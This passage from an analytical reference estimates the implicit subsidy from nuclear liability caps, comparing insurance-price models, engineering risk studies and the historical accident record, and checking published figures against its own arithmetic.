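This model has the opposite fault. If accidents are as rare as the premium allows, nearly every accident must use up the whole $160 million policy. By this reference's arithmetic, 97% of accidents in the model cost more than $160 million, and half cost more than about $680 million. An accident costing between $1 million and $160 million would happen once in 64,000 reactor-years, but Three Mile Island, which fell in that range, happened after about 500 reactor-years.

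Horst's results are below, in 1985 dollars per reactor-year.

| Model | Worst case | Yearly chance of an accident over $1 million | Value of the cap before 1988 | Value after 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected original | $10 billion | 6.8% | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| With refunds | $10 billion | 2.5% | $28,000 | $3,000 |
| With refunds and a fixed accident frequency | $10 billion | 0.057% | $239,000 | $3,000 |
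| With refunds | $500 billion | 0.77% | $1.16 million | $0.96 million |
| With refunds and a fixed accident frequency | $500 billion | 0.057% | $5.11 million | $3.24 million |

Horst also replaced the log-logistic curve in the first two models with a Pareto curve, another standard choice for rare large losses, and got similar results. This is only mildly reassuring because the two curves fall similarly among large accidents. Apart from the size of the worst case, fixing the accident frequency made the most difference, changing the estimate for the old cap by a factor of more than eight.

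### When expected damage has no limit

The last two rows of the table use a worst case of $500 billion. Horst chose it because the NRC's $10 billion left out deaths and illness, though he admits the number is arbitrary. He kept the probability at 8 in 10 million, the same as for a $10 billion accident. The old cap is then worth $1.2 million to $5.1 million a year. The higher 1988 cap removes only 17% to 37% of that value, compared with at least nine-tenths when the worst case is $10 billion.

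With the larger worst case, the model with refunds has b = 0.70. Horst points out that expected damage is infinite whenever b is 1 or less, unless something cuts the curve off. The reason is clear if the damage scale is divided into tenfold steps, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion. Each step is ten times as wide as the one before, but the probability of reaching a given point in it is lower by a factor of 10^b, so the area under the curve is 10^(1−b) times as large.

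If b = 1.24, each step adds only 57% as much as the previous one, so the total settles down. Extending Horst's corrected curve from $10 billion all the way to infinity would raise the value of the old cap from $33,000 to just $67,000. If b = 1, every step adds the same amount and the total never stops growing. If b = 0.70, each step adds about twice as much as the one before. Moving the cut-off in Horst's $500 billion model to $5 trillion, on the same curve, would raise the value of the old cap from $1.16 million to about $2.5 million. (These extensions are this reference's arithmetic.)

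Real damage has some limit because a region contains only so many people and so much property. An economist can therefore always cut off the curve at some maximum, M, and get a finite estimate. But when b is 1 or less, most of that estimate comes from damage near M, so it depends mainly on M and the probability attached to it.

Under the insurers' fixed pricing rule, which McClure gives in a version extended to $74 million, the price of each million dollars of cover is roughly inversely proportional to the damage at which that cover starts to pay. This corresponds to b = 1, which is exactly the borderline value.

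If that pattern continued upwards from the $280,000 of expected claims, the old cap would be worth about $133,000 per reactor-year with a $10 billion worst case, by this reference's arithmetic. Each further tenfold increase in the worst case would add $106,000. The implied probability of a $10 billion accident would be about six times the NRC's. The underwriters' prices therefore give no good reason to rule out a curve with an infinite average, though they don't show that b = 1 is correct. The underwriters settled on the rule by judgment, and McClure wrote after a decade of business that the pools still didn't know whether their premiums were generally too high or too low.

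### Limits that need no curve

The premium and the NRC's estimate set some limits on the value of the cap, even without assuming a particular shape for the curve. The calculations are this reference's own, not published results. They rely only on the fact that S(x) can't rise as x increases, since every accident that does more than $2 billion of damage also does more than $1 billion.

Insurers pay $160 million in every accident that exceeds their limit. If they expect to pay $280,000 a year in total, such accidents can happen with a probability of at most 0.28/160, or 0.00175. Accidents costing more than $560 million can't be more frequent than that. At the other end, the NRC's estimate sets S(10,000) at 0.0000008. So everywhere between $560 million and $10 billion, the curve must lie between these two probabilities, and the range is $9,440 million wide:

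Lowest value = 9,440 × 0.0000008 = 0.0076
Highest value = 9,440 × 0.00175 = 16.5

The old cap was therefore worth between about $7,600 and $16.5 million per reactor-year before loading, with the high figure more than 2,000 times the low one. For the cap after 1988, the same calculation gives about $2,300 to $5.0 million.

The lowest value would be right if no accident caused between $560 million and $10 billion of damage. The highest would be right if every accident caused a little under $10 billion of damage and accidents happened once in 571 reactor-years. Neither assumption is believable, but both fit the premium and the NRC's estimate, as does Horst's $33,000. Where an estimate falls in the range therefore depends on the choice of curve.

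Dubin and Rothwell's $60 million estimate is above the range, even after adding 30% loading, which raises the maximum to about $23.6 million. They reached it only because they misread the insurance contract. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's $13.3 million estimate is inside the range but near the top, so it holds only if large accidents are both frequent and almost as bad as the worst case.

Better information about how insurers set prices would narrow the range somewhat. If Horst is right that refunds and expenses take up most of the premium, and the refund is close to certain, only about $90,000 a year is left for claims. The maximum would then drop from $16.5 million to about $5.3 million. Any part of the premium that compensates insurers for tying up capital would lower the maximum further.

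These adjustments all lower the maximum but leave the minimum unchanged, and the assumed worst case matters more than any of them. If the worst accident costs $500 billion and has the same probability of 8 in 10 million, the limits for the old cap become about $400,000 and $874 million. Horst's two estimates for that scenario, $1.2 million and $5.1 million, are both near the bottom of that range.

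The maximum also depends on the insurers' judgment. It is the highest value consistent with their prices if they expected premiums to cover claims, and it would be too low if they had underestimated the risk. Applying Horst's calculations to later years also assumes that reactor safety has not changed since 1985.

Current premiums are still consistent with a very wide range of subsidy estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives an average annual premium of $1.1 million for a one-reactor site. If 70% of that went to expected claims, accidents costing more than the $500 million of cover could happen at most once in about 650 years at such a site. Each billion dollars of possible damage above today's cap would then be worth at most $1.54 million a year to the operator. The highest off-site cost in the licence-renewal studies collected by Arceneaux and colleagues is $56.8 billion. With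 that as the worst case and a cap of $16.3 billion, the maximum subsidy is about $62 million per reactor-year. The minimum depends on the probability of the worst case, which has to be estimated from something other than insurance prices.

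## Estimates built from engineering risk studies

Insurance prices only loosely constrain the probability of a very costly accident, so some economists have used engineers' estimates from probabilistic risk assessment. The engineers list the ways a plant's equipment and operators could fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine these estimates to get the yearly probability of accidents that have never happened.

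### From a failed part to a damages bill

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) applied the method to five American plants. The engineers began with the events that can start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each event they drew a tree that branches wherever a safety system might work or fail, so each path is a possible accident. They broke each system down into its pumps, valves and operator actions. Most failure rates came from experience at all commercial plants, but the engineers used a plant's own record for key parts where that record clearly differed from the general experience. They also allowed for human error, such as forgetting to put a pump back into service after maintenance or misdiagnosing an accident in progress.

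Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that accident. Adding the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency. Core damage means roughly that the fuel has lost its cover of cooling water and won't get it back soon.

In the rest of the study, the engineers estimated whether the containment building would hold, how much radioactive material would escape, and how many people it would harm given the weather, the population and the evacuation. Where they lacked data, they relied on expert judgment, and they convened panels for some key questions, such as how often the seals on coolant pumps fail. A computer then sampled from the experts' ranges many times, so the results are ranges too. The NRC cautions that the average of a very wide range can depend mostly on its highest values, and that an estimated average may be off by a factor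 of about two because of random sampling alone.

The summary results are in deaths and radiation doses, so an economist has to put a price on the harm before reading off the value of the cap. If accident i has a yearly probability pᵢ and does Dᵢ of off-site damage, then:

Implicit subsidy = Σ pᵢ × (Dᵢ − L), over all accidents with Dᵢ > L, plus loading

This is the earlier integral in steps instead of a smooth curve.

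Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50. If the failures are unrelated, both generators fail together 1 time in 2,500. But contaminated fuel or a bad repair procedure could disable both at once. If a tenth of failures have such a shared cause, both generators fail together about 1 time in 430.

Suppose also that the operators fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10, and that containment then fails 1 time in 10. A large release then happens about once in 860,000 years. The damage is $80 billion if the wind blows towards a city, which it does a quarter of the time, and $10 billion otherwise. Only the $80 billion outcome exceeds a $16 billion cap, so the cap is worth $64 billion × 1/4 × 1/860,000, or about $18,600 a year before loading. If the engineers had treated the generator failures as unrelated, the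 estimate would have been $3,200 a year.

### The Congressional Budget Office's $600,000

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, written for the Congressional Budget Office, Falk (2008) used the NRC's work to value the cap at about $600,000 per reactor-year. The cap was then about $10 billion. He concluded that it was probably worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

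Falk took his accident probabilities from the NRC's study of Surry, a plant in Virginia, because utilities planned to build several new reactors in parts of the Southeast with roughly similar population densities. According to that study, an accident that started inside the plant and killed more than 10 people would happen at most once in a million years, and so would a fire that led to more than 1,000 deaths.

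For injuries and property damage he turned to *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development*, in which Aldrich, Sprung and colleagues (1982) modelled a release at Limerick, a plant near Philadelphia. He used the Limerick results to infer what an accident at Surry would cost, at $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. He concluded that an accident causing about $500 billion of damage would happen 3 times in 100 million years, and that the long-run average was about $600,000 a year. The multiplication gives something else:

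$500,000,000,000 × 3 / 100,000,000 = $15,000

So the published average is 40 times what this accident would produce. The web version of the chapter, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, has the same figures and wording, so the discrepancy is not a document conversion error. The office's separate supplement, *The Methodology Behind the Levelized Cost Analysis*, explains the electricity cost model in detail but does not show how the accident estimate was calculated.

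The supplement assumes that a nuclear plant runs for 40 years, and 40 years at $15,000 comes to exactly $600,000. One guess, therefore, is that Falk gave the expected damage over a plant's whole life as a yearly figure. Another is that he multiplied $500 billion by a probability close to the once-in-a-million ceiling, which would give about $500,000.

Smaller fatal accidents could in principle make up the missing $585,000. But the two ceilings from the Surry study imply at most 2 accidents in a million years that kill more than 1,000 people, so the damage would have to average at least about $290 billion per accident.

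Falk's conclusion about electricity costs still holds after the correction. He allowed for the Surry figures being too low by a factor of 10, and calculated that an extra $6 million a year would raise the cost of nuclear electricity by 1%. That is about right for a 1,050-megawatt reactor, given the supplement's cost of $72.31 per megawatt-hour and its assumption that plants run at 90% of capacity. An estimate of $15,000 a year in expected damage would have to be too low by a factor of 400 to reach 1%. A $500 billion accident would then happen about once in 83,000 reactor-years, or roughly once every 900 years in today's US fleet.

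The 1% leaves out most of what an insurer would charge, though. Falk defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for $10 billion of cover, but he calculates only expected damage. In the worked example near the start of this report, investors wanted an extra 1% a year on money set aside for the worst case. On those terms, $490 billion would cost $4.9 billion a year, or about $47 million for each of the 104 reactors then operating. That is nearly 8% of the cost of a new plant's electricity. (All of this arithmetic is the report's own.)

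The $500 billion figure is also doubtful. Aldrich and colleagues assumed that the same releases occurred at 91 sites, each with a 1,120-megawatt reactor, and used local weather and population to calculate the harm. Robert Bernero, who directed risk analysis at the NRC, wrote in the foreword that the results "do not represent nuclear power risk" and that people should quote the absolute numbers only with their probabilities. Falk attached a probability, but took it from a study of a different plant that made different assumptions about the release.

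If deaths were the only damage and each were valued at $5 million, a $500 billion accident would kill 100,000 people. The NRC's *Mean Consequences for Surry Population Density for 0 to 100 Miles* (2000) lists the average harm from several modelled releases. It gives about 2,100 deaths, nearly all from cancer, for the release labelled as coming from the 1990 study, and about 11,800 for the worst release. At the same value per death, these would cost $10.5 billion and $59 billion. Injuries, property damage and unlucky weather would add to those costs, but $500 billion still seems a better fit for an accident near Philadelphia than for one at Surry, in rural Virginia.

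Falk noted that he made the estimate to see how sensitive electricity costs were to the cap, and that readers should not treat it as precise. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the expected damage is small if the engineers are right. No derivation is shown for the $600,000 figure.

### Estimates for France

*An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (Faure and Fiore, 2009) reports Fiore's earlier estimates of the subsidy to French reactors. At the time, French law capped the operator's liability at €91 million per accident. The state would pay the next €140 million and other treaty countries up to €150 million more. Fiore also estimated the subsidy under a cap of €700 million, from a 2004 amendment to the treaties that was not yet in force.

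She used three yearly probabilities of a core melt, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. In the risk studies she used, 19% of melts would cause a major release, and the other 81% would cost less than €500 million each. She assumed that the worst major accident would cost between €10 billion and €100 billion. She fitted a curve using the method of Dubin and Rothwell and of Heyes and Liston-Heyes, with an insurer's risk premium of 5% or 10% of the total. Her estimates of the subsidy ran from €140,000 to €3.3 million per reactor-year for the €91 million cap, and from €19,000 to €2.8 million for the €700 million cap.

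These values are higher than her own inputs allow. The 81% of melts that cost less than €500 million add nothing to expected damage above a €700 million cap. If no accident costs more than the worst case, C, expected damage above the cap can't exceed the probability of a melt × 0.19 × (C − €0.7 billion). The last column of the table gives that maximum, calculated for this report. The published values are those with a 5% risk premium.

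| Worst case | Yearly probability of a melt | Published, €91 million cap | Published, €700 million cap | Maximum from the same inputs, €700 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | €670,000 | €320,000 | €177,000 |
| €10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | €290,000 | €80,000 | €17,700 |
| €10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | €150,000 | €20,000 | €1,800 |
| €100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | €3.3 million | €2.8 million | €1.89 million |
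| €100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | €1.09 million | €730,000 | €189,000 |
| €100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | €870,000 | €540,000 | €18,900 |

Every published value for the higher cap is above its maximum, including those for worst cases of €40 billion and €70 billion. The published values are about 50% to 80% above the maximum at the highest melt probability and 11 to 33 times the maximum at the lowest. A risk premium of 5% or 10% is too small to explain these gaps.

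Faure and Fiore don't publish their calculations, so the cause is uncertain, but the pattern resembles the faulty Canadian results. Making a core melt a hundred times rarer should cut the expected damage a hundredfold, yet the estimate drops only from €3.3 million to €870,000. Fiore seems to have adopted the poor curve fitting along with the method. The figures in the last column better reflect the French risk studies.

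Even the published figures are small compared with the cost of producing electricity. Faure and Fiore spread them over the 7 billion kilowatt-hours that a typical French reactor produces each year. The highest comes to less than €0.0005 per kilowatt-hour, about 1.6% of the production cost of €0.03. They conclude that EDF, which runs all the French reactors, could afford to cover the full risk. This conclusion assumes that an insurer would cover accidents of up to €100 billion for little more than the expected claims.

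### What the studies leave out

Risk studies leave out some events because they are rare, and this matters more for valuing a cap than for improving a plant. For tornadoes, floods and aircraft crashes, the NRC's engineers made deliberately cautious estimates of how often each event would happen, and dropped those with low estimates, for example below 1 in a million a year. Suppose one of the dropped events had a probability just under that threshold and always led to a $500 billion accident. It would add almost $500,000 a year to the expected damage, more than thirty times the $15,000 that follows from Falk's numbers. Few tornadoes would cause an accident that large, but screening by frequency doesn't rule out that the dropped events matter for estimates of the largest losses.

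The NRC covered earthquakes and fires for only two of the five plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. It had two different sets of earthquake frequencies, considered them equally valid, and published results for both. Falk quotes upper limits for fires and for accidents that start inside the plant, but no figure for earthquakes. The NRC considered only reactors running at full power and left accidents during shutdown or at low power to later work.

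Faure and Fiore exclude even more. They leave out accidents caused by human mistakes, natural disasters or hostilities because they say nobody can foresee such events or estimate their probability. The NRC's engineers did estimate probabilities for operator errors and earthquakes, though the estimates were uncertain. Leaving out accidents with these causes amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

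Sabotage is harder to include. The NRC doesn't list it among the outside events considered, and failure rates from normal operation are little help in estimating it. In the invented example, two generators rarely fail together because their failures are mostly unrelated, but a saboteur who understood the plant would disable both.

Used fuel is another source of risk because it stays radioactive in storage pools after it leaves the reactor. NRC staff modelled an accident in such a pool one year after a plant had permanently closed. Assuming Surry's population density, they expected 2,000 to 7,000 cancer deaths within 100 miles. At Falk's price per death, that is $10 billion to $35 billion, excluding property damage. An estimate per reactor-year would miss this accident because the reactor is no longer operating.

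Several reactors can also fail together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of severe accident risks*, the Surry analysis behind the NRC's study, covers only Unit 1 of a two-unit plant. A flood or earthquake that cuts power to one reactor will probably cut power to its neighbour too, and an emergency at one can stop people from working on the other.

Falk's list of damages includes deaths, injuries and property, but he doesn't mention the cost of evacuation or lost business in uncontaminated areas. He also starts from fatal accidents and suggests that the $10 billion cap might cover nonfatal ones. But radiation killed few people, if any, at Fukushima, and the plant's owner still needed more than $120 billion in government loans.

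The model itself may be wrong, and this could outweigh everything else. The NRC advises caution with any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because of the uncertainties that remain in the method. Between its 1975 study and the 1990 one, engineers discovered failures that they had missed or underrated, including leaking pump seals and hidden links between safety systems. (They also found new ways to stop an accident before the core melts, so the corrections don't all go one way.)

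Falk's probability of 3 in 100 million is less than 1/300 of the NRC's threshold. It should be lower, because it describes a catastrophic release rather than core damage, but it can't be more reliable than the core damage estimate it depends on. If there is a 99% chance that it is right and a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the average is about 13 in 100 million, and the expected damage rises from $15,000 to about $65,000 a year. More than three-quarters of the $65,000 comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Historical accident frequencies avoid this problem because they include accidents the engineers failed to imagine, though they have other serious problems.

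### Smaller releases in newer studies

Defenders of the industry reply that the old studies greatly exaggerated the harm. *Low risk from major accident consequences*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports on a newer NRC study that was nearly finished at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident. The study predicted "essentially zero immediate deaths" and a very small increase in the risk of dying of cancer. For the accidents it examined, that risk was thousands of times lower than the NRC's own safety goal and millions of times lower than the general risk of dying of cancer in the United States, even assuming that the smallest dose of radiation does some harm.

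If that is right, Falk's $500 billion is far too high, because he calculated it from deaths and injuries. But the NRC examined only selected accidents, and the value of a cap may depend mostly on the others. Cancer risk is also a poor measure of cost. People avoid radiation by leaving, and the longer they stay away, the more they lose in homes, land and work.

The licence-renewal studies that Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimate economic costs directly. Their highest figure, $56.8 billion, is $40.5 billion above the current US cap. By this report's arithmetic, the cap's value for an accident of that size, before any loading, is about $1,200 per reactor-year at Falk's probability of 3 in 100 million, $40,500 at 1 in a million, and $405,000 at 1 in 100,000.

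## Estimates based on the record of accidents

Another way to estimate how often severe accidents happen is to divide the number on record by the number of reactor-years of operation. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) counts 11 reactors whose cores partly or wholly melted in about 14,400 reactor-years worldwide, or about one for every 1,300 reactor-years. Engineering studies usually estimate one core melt for every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years.

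The world total has since grown by roughly 400 reactor-years a year, to about 20,000 by this reference's estimate. GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation in 2026. Reactors still running account for about 13,500 reactor-years of the total, based on the ages in *Age Distribution*, a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and closed reactors account for the rest. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, so the same 11 melts now amount to about one per 1,800 reactor-years.

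### What to count

Because there have been so few accidents, the estimated accident rate depends heavily on which events are counted. One tsunami caused three of Lévêque's 11 core melts, the three at Fukushima. Others, such as Three Mile Island, released little radioactive material. A cap of $16.3 billion matters only after a very large release, and power reactors have had two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

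The table shows how the accident frequency changes with the number of accidents counted. The calculations were made for this report, and the regional reactor-years come from *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). The region outside Eastern Europe is a rough stand-in for Western reactor designs.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
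| Melted cores | 11 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 3,600 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Core-melt accidents, with Fukushima as one | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 4,900 to 1 in 1,200 |
| Large releases | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| Large releases outside Eastern Europe, 1980–2014 | 1 | 12,700 | 1 in 12,700 | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Core melts in North America, 1980–2014 | 0 | 4,200 | None seen | Rarer than 1 in 1,100 |

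The interval excludes frequencies at which a count as high, or as low, as the real one would have less than a 1 in 40 chance. The interval in the top row is too narrow because it treats the three Fukushima melts as independent. The bottom row shows that a clean record is weak evidence of a low frequency, because 35 years without a core melt in North America would not be surprising even if the true frequency were 1 in 2,000.

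Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the record and the engineering estimates. If core melts happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about two by now, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,200. The record also lies outside the engineers' own margin of error for the Surry plant. Experts gave a 5% chance that the plant's core-melt frequency was above 1.3 in 10,000 reactor-years, or about one in 7,700, and the observed frequency in Lévêque's data is almost six times that limit. Lévêque considers the defence that the record falls within the margin, but he misreads the limit as one in 769 reactor-years, which would cover the record.

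The timing of the accidents gives more support to the engineers' estimates. Six of the nine had happened by the end of 1980, when the industry was small. The three since then, at Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima, occurred over about 18,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that period are statistically compatible with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, but hardly with 1 in 100,000.

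The Japanese government had to choose among such counts when it estimated the cost of nuclear power in 2011. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Estimation of Accident Risk Cost in Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) combined several accident frequencies with a single accident cost of about 5 trillion yen. These are its results for a plant running 70% of the time.

| Basis | Yearly frequency per reactor | Cost per kilowatt-hour |
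|---|---|---|
| International safety standard for large early releases | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007 yen |
| World record: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 1 in 2,900 | 0.24 yen |
| Japanese record: three reactors at Fukushima | 1 in 500 | 1.4 yen |

The cost estimates vary 200-fold even though they assume the same damage. The lowest figure is based on the assumption that future reactors will meet the standard, not on observation. Counting Fukushima as one accident would cut the Japanese frequency to 1 in 1,500.

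The expected number of accidents across many reactors can also be mistaken for a probability. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) describes a French newspaper article that multiplied a rate of four reactor explosions in 14,000 reactor-years by Europe's 143 reactors and 30 years. The article got 1.22 and concluded that an accident was certain. But 1.22 is the average number of accidents expected over that period, and the corresponding probability of at least one is about 70%, by this report's calculation.

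### Combining the record with engineering estimates

Throwing out 40 years of engineering knowledge because of a few accidents seems wrong, and so does ignoring the accidents. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, lets an analyst use both. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque treat the engineers' estimate as if it were experience, equal to *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. After *y* real accidents in *E* real reactor-years, the revised frequency is

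(a + y) / (b + E)

(Formally, *a* and *b* describe a gamma distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible frequency.)

The NRC's 1990 study of five plants estimated the frequency of core damage at about 9 in 100,000 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque rounded this to one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. They then added ten actual core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, counting Fukushima once and including a small experimental reactor in Idaho. This gives 11 in 25,000, or about 1 in 2,300. With today's 20,000 reactor-years, it would be 11 in 30,000, or 1 in 2,700.

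The accident record dominates here because the engineers' estimate is given the weight of only one accident. Someone with more confidence in the engineers would increase *a* and *b* in the same proportion. These calculations, made for this reference, show that the choice of weight determines the estimate for the large releases that matter to a liability cap.

| Engineers' estimate of large releases | Treated as | After 2 releases in 20,000 reactor-years |
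|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 accident in 100,000 reactor-years | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 accident in 1,000,000 reactor-years | 1 in 340,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000, held with less confidence | 0.1 accidents in 100,000 reactor-years | 1 in 57,000 |

The last two rows start from the same best guess, but their results differ by a factor of six. An analyst therefore needs to know both the engineering estimate and how much to trust it. Lévêque complains that published studies rarely give a margin of error for the overall figure.

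The formula also gives an accident in 1959 as much weight as one in 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tried two ways to correct this. In the first, the frequency falls steadily, by an estimated rate of about 11% a year. The estimate for 2010 was 1 in 103,000, close to the engineering figures, and Fukushima more than tripled it to 1 in 31,000. The second gradually gives less weight to older evidence, so recent years matter most. Fukushima raises this estimate from 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 512, a 44-fold increase, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

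The 44-fold rise is implausible as a forecast. At 1 in 512 per reactor-year, the 433 reactors then in the world fleet would have had a core melt about every 14 months. The model would have lowered its estimate after each year without an accident, but a method whose results change this much after one accident is a poor basis for estimating a yearly subsidy.

### The cost of one accident

Estimates of accident costs differ almost as much as estimates of accident frequency. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Chernobyl at $32 billion, while Lévêque cites an estimate by Belarus of $235 billion for its own losses alone. For Three Mile Island, Wheatley and colleagues use $2.8 billion, but later work by the same group uses about $10 billion, according to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*. Both figures are far above the $71 million insurance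 payout because most of the loss was the operator's own.

Estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident have risen. In October 2011, a Japanese government committee estimated 5.5 trillion yen for extra decommissioning and the first two years of compensation. By 2019, the official estimate was 22 trillion yen ($198 billion), according to Earth Track. The Japan Center for Economic Research put the cost between 35 and 81 trillion yen ($315 billion to $728 billion). The low figure assumes that the operator entombs the plant in concrete and releases the contaminated water into the sea, while the high figure includes treating water and soil.

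*Massive radiological releases profoundly differ from controlled releases* (Pascucci-Cahen and Momal, 2012), published by the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, breaks down the estimated cost to France of two kinds of core melt, in billions of euros.

| Cost | Severe accident, with limited release | Major accident, with massive release |
|---|---|---|
| At the plant | 6 | 8 |
| Health, farming and emergency measures | 9 | 53 |
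| Contaminated land and relocation | 11 | 110 |
| Lost exports and tourism | 47 | 166 |
| Effects on power production | 44 | 90 |
| Total, rounded | 120 | 430 |

The estimated cost of a major accident ranges from 60% below the central estimate to 120% above it, or roughly €170 billion to €950 billion, and could be higher if a large city were polluted.

The totals are misleading for valuing a cap. The operator bears the costs at the plant with or without one. The power costs come mostly from political decisions to close other reactors early, and nobody could easily sue for those. Lost exports and tourism are harder to classify because they include clean food that customers refused to buy. Japan's 2011 compensation estimate included 1.3 trillion yen for losses from "harmful rumor", but an American court might not award them. Excluding all three categories leaves €20 billion for the severe accident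 and €163 billion for the major one. The severe accident figure is not far above the present US cap, so nearly all of the cap's value must come from massive releases.

### The cap's value at a historical frequency

Suppose that a large release does $150 billion of off-site damage, somewhat less than the French figure of €163 billion. That is $133.7 billion above the present US cap. With two large releases in 20,000 reactor-years, the cap is worth

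$133.7 billion × 1/10,000 = $13.4 million per reactor-year

before loading, or about 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same accident has a very different value at other frequencies. (All figures in this example are this reference's own arithmetic.)

| Frequency of a large release | Basis | Value of the cap per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,800 | Record, top of the interval | $48 million |
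| 1 in 10,000 | Record | $13.4 million |
| 1 in 40,000 | Record combined with an engineering estimate of 1 in 100,000 | $3.3 million |
| 1 in 83,000 | Record, bottom of the interval | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Engineering estimate | $134,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Engineering target for a new French design | $13,400 |

With the $47.8 billion limit for an accident at three reactors, the $13.4 million would drop to $10.2 million.

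Another method uses the costs of two real accidents instead of an assumed one. Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion and that of Chernobyl at $32 billion, in 2013 dollars. If today's cap is applied to each accident, the costs above it total $165.6 billion, or $8.3 million per reactor-year when spread across 20,000 reactor-years. The record therefore points to a subsidy of around $10 million per reactor-year, but nine-tenths of the excess comes from Fukushima alone.

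Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, decline to choose between the record and the engineers. They calculate the expected cost under each and take a weighted average:

Expected cost = α × cost at the worst frequency + (1 − α) × cost at the best frequency

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how cautious the decision-maker wants to be when experts disagree. For a new reactor of the French EPR design in Britain, they assume that a large release costs €180 billion. Its frequency is 1 in 10,000 reactor-years based on the accident record and 1 in 10 million based on the manufacturer's estimate. They also assume that a core melt without a release costs €2.6 billion and is ten times as likely as a large release.

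By this report's calculation, the expected cost is €20.6 million a year at worst and €20,600 at best, the latter being the engineers' estimate. Giving the accident record a weight of only 1% (α = 0.01) yields about €226,000, eleven times the engineers' estimate. Bizet and Lévêque still consider the cost small. At worst it is €1.70 per megawatt-hour (0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour), far below the cost of building and running a new plant.

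### A curve fitted to past losses

Two accidents provide little evidence about how the probability of very costly accidents falls as the cost rises. Wheatley and colleagues therefore collected 174 events since 1946, including small ones, and fitted a curve to their costs. They counted any accident at a nuclear energy facility that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage, and added $6 million to its cost for each death.

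They found that events costing more than $20 million now happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, which is about one a year worldwide. For events since 1980, the costs follow a Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.55. With the middle value for the rate, and x in millions of 2013 dollars,

S(x) = 0.0025 × (x/20)^(−0.55)

Because the exponent is below 1, expected damage depends mainly on where the curve is cut off. Wheatley and colleagues tried cut-offs at one, ten and a hundred times the cost of Fukushima. They argue that the highest isn't absurd, since an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could destroy tens of trillions of dollars of property.

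Their curve implies the following values for today's US cap. These are this reference's own calculations. They ignore inflation since 2013 and count anything beyond the worst case as a worst case.

| Worst case | Value of the cap per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| $166 billion | $4.2 million |
| $1.66 trillion | $15.9 million |
| $16.6 trillion | $49 million |

Leaving out accidents beyond the cut-off, as Wheatley and colleagues do, would reduce the $4.2 million to $1.6 million. They also found signs that the very largest accidents are worse than the curve predicts, and call these accidents "dragon-kings", meaning extremes that don't follow the same distribution as smaller events. Using their flatter curve for accidents above $1.1 billion would raise the $4.2 million to $7.7 million. The evidence for that curve is thin, because in their test of costs, chance would produce such outliers about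 one time in ten.

The data are only loosely suited to valuing a cap. The costs include the operator's own losses, and the events include some at fuel plants and mines. The third-costliest event, at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995, was a coolant leak at an experimental reactor that did almost no harm outside the plant, yet its recorded cost is $15.5 billion. Wheatley and colleagues relied on sources in English, which may help explain why the accident rate in their data is three times as high in North America as in Western Europe. Only two of the 174 events cost more than the present US cap, so the curve above that level is still mostly an extrapolation.

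*The external costs of nucleair power*, by the Dutch research consultancy CE Delft, gives a similar estimate. It puts the uninsured risk of a plant with €700 million of cover at several million euros a year. Allowing for people's aversion to catastrophic risk can make this cost dozens of times higher.

### Charging for a whole accident

Some much larger figures from the same period come from charging operators for an accident as if it were certain. The best known are from a study by the insurance research firm Versicherungsforen Leipzig, dated 1 April 2011, three weeks after the Fukushima accident began. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study.

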